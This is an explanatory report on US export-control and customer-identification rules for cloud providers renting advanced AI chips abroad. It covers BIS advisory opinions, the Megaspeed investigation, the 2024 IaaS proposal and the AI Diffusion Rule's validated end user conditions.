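# US customer-screening and reporting rules for American cloud companies' overseas data centers

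## Why renting a chip abroad was not an export, and who used the gap

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has required licenses to sell the most advanced artificial intelligence chips to China. But many users of these chips rent them instead of buying them. They run their own software on processors, storage and networks rented over the internet, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The largest providers are the American companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle (here called the hyperscalers), all of which run data centers abroad.

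Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent the same chip in a third country. Washington has tried three remedies. In January 2024, BIS proposed that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. It later offered to approve data centers in advance if they met certain conditions. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licenses for chips going to data centers that give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries large-scale remote access, meaning use over a network without taking delivery. Whether American companies' foreign sites should have to identify customers and report to Washington depends partly on why the law did not cover rentals and partly on whose data centers the Chinese customers used.

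### Movement, not access

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover three kinds of event. An export sends an item out of the United States, as when an American company ships Nvidia servers from California to its own data center in Malaysia. A reexport sends the item from one foreign country to another, as when the company later trucks the servers to Thailand. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within one foreign country, as when the company sells the servers to a Malaysian bank. BIS can require a license for any of these. Letting a customer in Shanghai log in to the same servers is none of the three. *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (Villasenor 2011) points out that privacy and security law focus on access, while export control mostly concerns movement.

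In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." It also held that the provider was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed, since the customer got the main benefit of exporting the results. Because the service was not subject to the EAR, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

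The letter had limits. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals would be exporting them. A US provider still needed a license if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Treasury sanctions could also apply. The company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations.

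One of BIS's answers concerned a license exception called APP, which let certain computers go abroad without individual licenses. The exception already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers, physically or "computationally", so BIS had attached a remote-access condition to exported hardware before 2009. But BIS held that the condition did not apply in a cloud that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which user was on which system. That practical objection fits the present market poorly, since a single customer may now lease thousands of identified processors.

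The second opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning to software. When a foreign user runs a program on a US server without downloading it, the user sends and receives data but the program stays on the server, so no software is exported. The opinion does not address chip rental as such, though lawyers commonly cite it alongside the first. The law firm Latham & Watkins cautioned in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that the opinions are specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

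They mattered little until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling AI chips. In October 2023 BIS tightened the controls with a headquarters test, which judges a buyer by where it or its ultimate parent company is based (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). License applications for most destinations outside the arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5) would get a presumption of approval, but not if the buyer's parent was based in one of those countries or in Macau. A Chinese group could therefore not escape scrutiny by buying chips through a Singapore subsidiary, but it could still rent them. Before the November 2026 rule, export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to places where shipping the same hardware would have needed a license, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing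 Capabilities* (2026).

### Three ways US law applies to a data center in Malaysia

US law can apply to a foreign data center because of the nationality of its operator, the origin of its chips, or the identity of its customers.

| Hook | What it covered before November 2026 | US hyperscaler in Malaysia | Foreign operator in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's nationality | Services that a US person knows will assist certain weapons work; most sanctions duties | Yes | No, except for Americans on its staff |
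| Chip's US origin | Export, reexport and in-country transfer of the chip | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's identity | The same movements, when the recipient is on a blacklist or has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes | Yes |

The operator's nationality was the only basis for covering a service that involved no movement of goods. That coverage is incomplete even for the hyperscalers, because the EAR count an American company's foreign branch as a US person, but not a subsidiary it incorporates abroad.

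According to Latham & Watkins, the EAR apply to every US-origin item wherever it is, and to some foreign-made items that contain enough American content or come directly from American technology. Nvidia chips made in Taiwan fall into that last category, so a Malaysian company with no American owner, staff or office still needs US permission to send one to China.

Export controls restrict specific customers mainly through the Entity List, a blacklist kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A September 2025 BIS rule explains that listing a company adds license requirements for exports, reexports and in-country transfers to which it is a party. Under the 2009 reasoning, a listed company that only rented chips was not a party to any of these.

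So a duty that binds only American cloud providers misses every foreign competitor, while a condition on the chip follows the hardware to both.

### How the rules measure a chip

The chip controls need a yardstick that does not depend on product names. It is total processing performance (TPP): a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In symbols,

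TPP = TOPS × bit length

where TOPS is the peak rate in trillions of operations a second, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest product counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the SXM version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. The export rules count only the dense rate, which is half as much, and multiply it by the bit length, so 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. The data sheet's 16-bit rate is 1,979 with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. That is more than three times the October 2023 rule's main control threshold of 4,800. The November 2026 rule applies when a customer's combined computing power exceeds 12,000,000, which takes 758 H100s.

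### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is by far the best-documented case, and it involves two easily confused activities: renting chips outside China to Chinese companies, which was lawful, and moving chips into China, which was illegal without a license.

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed's website advertises systems built on Nvidia's H100 and the newer, Blackwell-generation GB200. The company supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Malaysian trade ministry told Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for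 illegal chip re-exports*, that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, owns no data center in the country and is a tenant that brings in its own servers and chips.

The scale of Megaspeed's deals became public on 1 December 2026, when Reuters published findings from the company's internal records. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, put the total at US$13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the same sum covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions over 2024 and 2025, so it should not be read as the value of the chips alone. The records also include about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

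Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. Paying for capacity is rental, but the deposits are harder to classify because they suggest that Apex helped finance the hardware it would use. Speedmatrix had also pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024, as Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. None of this shows that a chip went to China.

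Three governments have been looking into whether any did.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after what it called suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the site with Singaporean officers and interviewed Huang, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

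On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will deny license applications. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which means sending goods to an unauthorized user or use. The rule does not state that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous and denies that the unit ever diverted chips. A control based on customer identity works only once the customer has been listed. This listing came some two years after the investigation began, and four departments had wanted it for months, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm* (2026).

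Singapore began its own inquiry into possible false declarations in server purchases in February 2025, Greenwood and Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. The suspicion is that servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere. Police found insufficient evidence of that offense against Huang but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

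Malaysia is checking AI chip shipments for illegal reexports, and customs officers will assist the review, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026) in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Tan reported that importing AI chips into Malaysia requires no permit, but that since July 2025 anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country or through it has needed one. The ministry denied that its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant had cleared the company.

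All three inquiries concern where the servers went. In none of them is the suspected offense renting servers in Malaysia to Chinese customers. The closest thing to public evidence of restricted chips inside China is Bloomberg's report that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. If the report is right, the chips were smuggled or sold without a license, and checking the identity of cloud customers in Malaysia would not have caught it.

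### Other operators, and the hyperscalers

The remaining large cases look like plain rental. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet group Tencent, which is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. These details come from unnamed Financial Times sources, as relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Even if each chip rated no higher than an H100, 6,000 would total about 95 million TPP, roughly eight times the new rule's threshold.

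Earlier reports follow the same pattern:

- **INF Tech, Indonesia.** The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that this Shanghai company was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which the Indonesian telecom operator Indosat had bought.
- **Tencent, Japan.** The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka. The operator is Datasection, a Japanese company.
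- **ByteDance, Malaysia.** The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips there through an operator called Aolani Cloud.

At the time, US law required a license to rent out this capacity only if the operator was American and knew of a prohibited weapons use. No hyperscaler operates any of these sites.

The evidence that names hyperscalers is older and much smaller. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities, many of them linked to the state, seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named AWS, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, which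 gave it access to finished models rather than rented chips. Here too, the access itself broke no export rule. The reported details don't identify a data center, so they are weak evidence about overseas sites in particular.

By value, nearly all the public evidence concerns operators other than the American hyperscalers. This offers limited reassurance about the hyperscalers, because these cases surfaced through tenders, leaks and police inquiries, and cloud companies do not publish their customer lists. A hyperscaler may also not know that a university is using its services through an intermediary, since it would see only the reseller's name.

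The figures also do not provide an estimate of all Chinese use of restricted chips abroad. The four deals with reported chip counts (Nscale's in Indonesia and the three listed above) total about 59,000 processors, some of them only planned. Megaspeed's $13.3 billion cannot be added to this total because it includes financing as well as hardware.

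## Identifying foreign customers and reporting AI training

The US government's first remedy would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, including those who bought through a reseller. It began as a measure against hackers, which explains much of its design and several of its gaps.

### From hacking to AI training

Foreign hackers often attack American targets from rented American servers. They can open an account under a false name and abandon it before investigators obtain a court order. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump responded with Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which directed the Commerce Department to make US IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign account holders. The department had six months to write the rules, according to *Executive Order Seeks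 to Prevent Use of IaaS Cloud Services* (Edwards, 2021), but it took three years to issue a full proposal.

By then President Biden had added a second purpose. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used a US cloud to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a model counted if it met both of these conditions:

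- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- The training ran on a cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second.

(A lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, belonged to a separate duty on AI developers.)

These thresholds are very high. A cluster needs about 50,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations a second at the chip's dense 8-bit rate, or about 100,000 at its 16-bit rate, whereas the November 2026 rule starts at 758 H100s. A customer who rented that many for a year and got 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the training threshold.

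### What BIS proposed in January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), combined the two orders. It relied on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the export regulations, so it could cover cloud rental even though BIS had never treated that as an export.

Each US provider would have had to run a written customer identification program. The provider would first establish whether an applicant and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was any individual who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. If everyone was American, the duties ended there. From anyone else the provider had to collect:

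- the name and address, the place where the customer would use the service and, for a company, its place of incorporation and beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses that the customer used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider then had to check this information, through documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could fit the procedure to the risk, but had to decide in advance when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The 2021 order (Federal Register, 2021) had also listed a national identification number, which BIS dropped as too burdensome.

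These identification requirements separate Americans from foreigners but do not apply the headquarters test. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary would give its Singapore address, its place of incorporation and the names of the individuals who control it, but the list of required information had no entry for the ultimate parent company. Although an investigator could often work out the parent from those names, the provider had no explicit duty to do so.

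US providers had to ensure that their foreign resellers had their own customer identification programs. BIS could demand a copy of a reseller's program within ten days. A provider that learned a reseller was not running its program had to act, and had to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem. Under these rules, the Chinese intermediary that gave Shenzhen University access to AWS would have had to identify the university. Sichuan University's purchase of OpenAI tokens on Azure would probably have fallen outside the rule, because the definition of IaaS covered services that let customers run software of their own choosing.

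Each year, the provider would certify its own program and its resellers' programs to Commerce. It would describe how it verified customers and detected large training runs, list all its foreign resellers, and report how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. Customer names would stay with the provider until an investigator requested them.

Training runs were the exception. A provider had 15 days to report a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The clock started with the transaction or with the provider's knowledge of it, and knowledge included awareness of a high probability. A reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. BIS could ask follow-up questions, which the provider had to answer in another 15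 days. The report would cover:

- the customer and its ultimate owners;
- the estimated number of operations and the start and end dates;
- the chips in use;
- how the customer protected its trained model, including serious security breaches in the past four years.

A British or Japanese laboratory would have been as reportable as a Chinese one. Filing a report did not put the training on hold.

Commerce could exempt providers from the identity checks if their programs for detecting and deterring abuse were good enough, judged partly on their cooperation with law enforcement and other providers. The exemption did not cover training reports. The hyperscalers were the most likely to qualify because they have the largest security teams, so the companies with the most advanced chips might not have had to run the checks.

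Finally, Commerce could order "special measures" that banned or set conditions on accounts from a particular country or for a particular person. Each measure would last up to a year, with extensions, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Commerce could order them in response to a pattern of malicious cyber activity, but not because a customer was training a large model. If BIS had learned from a report that a Chinese company was training a frontier model on AWS, that alone would have given it no basis under this provision for closing the account.

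BIS estimated the annual cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The low estimate assumes 25 affected companies and the high one 1,837, most of them telecom resellers that probably do not sell cloud services. Neither is a good guide to a hyperscaler's costs, because BIS assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year, at about $39 a check. A company that opened 100,000 would spend $3.9 million, about fifty times the low estimate for checks across the whole industry. BIS also left out checks on existing customers, the resellers' own costs and any lost business. Still, even a fiftyfold underestimate would leave a small bill for companies that spend billions on data centers.

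### Branches, subsidiaries and foreign sites

The proposal covered a data center in Malaysia if it belonged to an American company. It defined a "US IaaS provider" as any US person offering such services, and "US person" included a company organized under American law and its foreign branches. A cloud product counted as American if a US person owned it or if it operated on American territory.

BIS agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a provider after commenters argued that covering them would exceed the 2021 order. But a subsidiary can still be a foreign reseller, which BIS defines as any foreign person who holds an account in order to supply the service to others.

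| Who owns the foreign site and signs up the customer | Result under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| The US company itself, or its foreign branch | Full duties |
| A foreign subsidiary reselling the parent's capacity | The parent must make it run an identification program and report training |
| A foreign subsidiary with its own data center and its own customers | Apparently no duty |
| A foreign operator, such as Megaspeed or Nscale | No duty, unless it resells a US company's cloud |

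The third row shows a serious gap, since large companies commonly run their foreign operations through local subsidiaries. A hyperscaler could perhaps have avoided the rule at a site by transferring the servers and contracts to such a subsidiary. The fourth row covers nearly all the Chinese leasing on public record.

### What a cloud provider can see

The case for these reports came from researchers who study computing power as a point of control over AI. Weeks before Biden's order, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a narrower scheme. It would have required identity checks only for customers whose total computation reached the level used to train models such as GPT-4, which at the time meant a handful of companies.

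They argued against a blanket ban on Chinese access. A chip can't be recovered once it is sold to China, but a provider can cut off rented access at any time and knows how much each customer uses. A ban would also push Chinese companies toward their own chips or other countries' clouds. They preferred to identify renters and deny large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List.

The method relies on billing. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can put a ceiling on what a customer has computed:

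operations ≤ chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

A customer renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the dense 16-bit rate, which is under the 10²⁶ threshold, but up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ at the 8-bit rate, which is over it. Billing records do not show which precision the customer used, or how much of the time went on experiments instead of one final training run (Egan and Heim suggest that total use may be two to four times the training run itself). They can therefore clear most customers and identify the few whom the provider needs to question.

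The few customers above the threshold should be easy to find. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team. For customers near the threshold, they suggest automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of it.

Telling training from other heavy use is harder. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that providers could probably recognize large-scale training and large-scale inference (running a finished model) from technical data they already hold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the likely signs: the number of chips, steady use near full capacity, and the pattern of traffic between chips. But providers cannot see what the model learned from, or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities,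 without opening the customer's code or data. This limits a rule about models useful in cyberattacks, because the provider can report that a run is large, but the government has to infer the rest from its size.

A customer might also disguise a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that their accuracy drops when a customer spreads training across providers. The best recent evidence on disguise comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which tested a different method, looking for the rhythm of training in a facility's electricity use. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of eight ways to hide a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step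 was effective. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93–267% more computing power to reach the same result.

These are simulations, and the method is meant for cases where the inspector does not trust the operator. If it works in real facilities, it may be more useful at a site like Megaspeed's than at a Microsoft site, because Microsoft could look at its own network data.

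None of this covers inference well. Egan and Heim left it out of their scheme, and the 2024 proposal required reports only on training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that heavy inference for harmful purposes would stand out from ordinary use. As more of the value of AI comes from running models at scale, a duty to report only training covers less of what a Chinese customer might want American chips for.

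### The objections

BIS received 21 comments on a September 2021 notice and summarized them in the 2024 proposal without attributing them to particular companies. The comments concerned the anti-hacking rules because the AI provisions did not yet exist, but most of the objections also apply to those provisions.

Some commenters said that capable attackers would get around identity checks. This seems right for ordinary hacking. Someone who needs one cheap server for a week can use a stolen identity, and checking millions of small accounts to stop them isn't worth the effort. The objection is much less convincing for a customer who wants ten thousand connected processors for three months, because that customer has to negotiate a contract, pay a very large bill and stay with the provider throughout. Shell companies remain a problem, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, and they suggest that the government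 investigate the largest customers itself.

Customers can also avoid a threshold by splitting an order. Bank customers did this with deposits when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Splitting is harder with AI because training works best on one tightly connected cluster, but a company could still rent several mid-sized clusters to train smaller models. A single provider can watch for linked accounts, but detecting a customer who uses several providers requires those providers to share information, and Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict that.

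The cost objection is strongest against the proposal's breadth. BIS wanted checks on every foreign account, including free trials, because hackers use small accounts. A rule aimed at AI could exempt nearly all of these accounts. Egan and Heim's threshold would do so, and a lower one, closer to the 758 H100s of the November 2026 rule, would still exempt anyone renting a few machines. Some commenters asked for flexibility according to risk, and BIS largely granted it, but providers would still have to check every foreign customer.

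Many commenters wanted the rule to give American police better access to internet domain records, which had become harder to get under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Others worried that providers would breach the GDPR by complying with the rule. The law firm Wiley Rein had already warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the 2021 order could expand the government's ability to track users. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that customer identity checks were incompatible with privacy rules.

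BIS replied, without analysis, that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. That reply is too hasty, because logs of internet addresses and the names of individual owners are personal data in Europe, and a European regulator need not accept an American agency's view of the exemptions. Two changes would reduce the problem. The provider could keep the records and hand them over only through legal process, as the proposal mostly provided already. A threshold would also limit the checks to large companies, and banks usually already know who owns those. Reporting a European laboratory's training run to the US government would still be awkward, and the simplest fix would be to drop that requirement.

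BIS seemed least sure about reseller liability. It asked for comments on the contractual difficulty of ending a relationship within 30 days, and admitted that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers. A provider that cuts off a reseller may also cut off thousands of innocent customers, but dropping the duty would let the intermediaries in the Chinese tenders continue as before. A reasonable compromise would require resellers to name only customers that use more than a set amount of computing power.

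Commenters on the special measures raised the risk that customers would move to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim also warn that American providers could become less attractive if the United States acts alone, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on other countries joining.

The leases described earlier support only part of this argument. The Chinese companies signed them while American clouds had no duty to identify anyone, so identity checks cannot have driven them away. But the leases do show that a customer who dislikes the checks can rent from other operators. If only American providers had been required to check identities, Washington would therefore have lost sight of some customers and the providers would have lost some sales, without denying a determined Chinese company much computing power. Egan and Heim propose starting with diplomacy, backed by the threat of withholding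 American chips. That threat is credible because nearly all these operators depend on Nvidia, and it would in effect tie the duty to the supply of chips instead of to the cloud company.

### What remains of the proposal

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS never adopted it. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the specific duties for foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place. A presidential message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), still lists it among the orders addressing the national cyber emergency.

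Commerce could still adopt identity checks and special measures. It could probably apply them to some resellers' customers, because the 2021 order mentions sub-lessees. It would likely need a new order or a new law to require reports on AI training. For now, American cloud companies have no obligations under the 2024 proposal, at home or abroad, though some must conduct due diligence under the November 2026 rule.

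Congress has since considered both a stronger and a weaker version. A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated 11 January, would have ordered Commerce to make US providers verify their foreign customers. It would also have required providers to tell the intelligence agencies when anyone associated with a listed foreign adversary was using their services.

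The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, which Gottheimer introduced in June with John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, is much milder. It would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Gottheimer's office said in its announcement that current law generally bars companies from giving customer records to the government, so a provider that voluntarily reports a suspicion takes a legal risk. Moolenaar said in the same announcement that the bill "will require" companies to verify their users, but its official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications", and Gottheimer's office describes the reports as voluntary.

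Removing that legal risk is worthwhile whatever else Congress does. The same law might have barred the 2024 training reports, since a regulation cannot normally override a statute. But permission to report does little if the provider has no duty to find out who the customer is, and a provider that suspects a large customer has a commercial reason not to report it.

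## Approving data centers in advance, with conditions

BIS's second remedy was to approve companies in advance to receive American chips, on condition that they check their customers. A company applies once, and if BIS accepts it as a validated end user, suppliers can ship controlled chips to its approved sites without a license for each shipment. In return, the company takes on security, screening and reporting duties, and it can lose its status if it breaks them. A company has a reason to accept these duties only where it would otherwise need a license.

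### The October 2024 program

BIS already ran a validated end user program for ordinary exports to China and India. On 2 October 2024 it opened the program to data centers outside the arms-embargoed countries, through a rule in the Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An applicant had to supply:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it;
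- an account of its dealings with organizations on US blacklists;
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and the logging of activity;
- an estimate of how much computing power each end use would need.

The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments would review the application, considering whether the host government had given assurances about safe use. BIS would then set conditions to fit the risk. Its examples included letting US officials inspect the site, barring anyone working for a company on the Entity List, and not providing computing power "above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern". Twice a year, the company would report its chip inventory, how it was using its capacity, and its customers.

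The limit on computing power is a control on remote access that came two years before the November 2026 rule. BIS did not have to change its view that renting out a chip is not an export, because the company would agree to the limit in exchange for the hardware. But the thresholds would appear in individual approval letters, so the earlier rule gave other companies no figure to use in planning.

The program's reach was also narrow. At the time, exporters needed a license to ship advanced chips mainly to the arms-embargoed countries, which the program excluded, and to a second group that included the Gulf states. Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan were in neither group, so a hyperscaler building in Malaysia didn't need a license and had no reason to apply to the program, and neither did Megaspeed.

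### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration closed that gap in its last week by requiring a license for advanced chips everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, then offered ways around the requirement that depended on where a company was based and where it wanted to build. It divided the world into what commentators called tiers:

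- **Top tier.** The United States and 18 others: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and, within the European Union, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Companies based and building there could generally buy chips without a license after certifying that they would follow certain rules.
- **Bottom tier.** The D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS kept its existing strict controls.
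- **Middle tier.** Everyone else, including Malaysia, India, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

For sites in the middle tier there were four main routes. The H100 figures below divide each limit by that chip's TPP of 15,832.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s | Customer list for BIS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Buyers not based in the bottom tier | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
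| Individual license | Companies without another authorization | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | About 50,000 | Not as a general rule |
| National validated end user | Companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier | Per company and country: 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Yes, on applying and twice a year |
| Universal validated end user | Companies based in the top tier | Shares of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company | No |

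BIS designed universal status for the hyperscalers. A single approval would let a company build anywhere outside the bottom tier, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. National status covered one country at a time and also required an arrangement between that country's government and the US government. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips sent to either kind of validated end user would not count against the country's allocation, an exemption that was the main reward for accepting the conditions.

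BIS set the national limits so that each company's cluster in a middle-tier country would stay about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind what BIS expected the most advanced models to need. A country's separate allocation could double if its government gave security assurances.

### Where a hyperscaler could put its chips

A US company with universal status faced three location limits. Let T be the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own anywhere in the world. Then:

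- computing power outside the United States ≤ 50% of T
- computing power outside the top tier ≤ 25% of T
- computing power in any one middle-tier country ≤ 7% of T

A hyperscaler that owns the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia, so it would need at least four countries to reach 250,000. If it reaches that limit, it can still place another 250,000 in countries such as Germany and Japan.

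At the 7% limit, a cloud company must have about 13 H100s elsewhere for each one in Malaysia, with at least seven of those 13 in the United States. The limits therefore grow with a company's domestic business. A company with 50,000 H100s in total could install only 3,500 in Malaysia.

The percentages also meant that a company with national status could be allowed to build more in one country than a hyperscaler with universal status. By the end of 2025, a Malaysian company with national status could have installed about 100,000 H100s at home, compared with 70,000 for the hyperscaler in the example. To match the national limit for 2027, the hyperscaler would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide. Since companies from the top tier could also apply for national status, a hyperscaler could apparently have chosen it over universal status to build more in Malaysia, but it would have had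 to give BIS its customer list.

### Security, screening and reporting

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and have an outside assessor confirm it every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Sites needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a bottom-tier country, and had to vet more closely anyone who had worked for a company based in one. The main physical, cyber and personnel requirements would have applied from January 2026.

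Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested timing a signal's round trip between the chip and a nearby secure server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the signal returns within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers from the server. Verifying location this way would do more than any check on cloud customers to address the suspicion in the Megaspeed inquiries that servers declared for one country went to another.

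The chips' owner had to apply, and a separate operator needed its own authorization. So Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix could not have avoided review by renting space in someone else's building. Applicants also had to report debts to companies based in bottom-tier countries. It is less clear whether that covered the deposits from Apex, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, because the condition did not mention parent companies.

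The customer rules were stricter than the 2024 proposal in one respect. Without permission from BIS, a validated end user could not rent out capacity to train an advanced closed model (one trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private) for any company headquartered outside the top tier of countries. The 2024 proposal would have required only a report. Because the ban depended on where the customer was headquartered, it would have stopped a Swiss or Indian laboratory as well as a Chinese one, even if the laboratory rented servers in Ireland.

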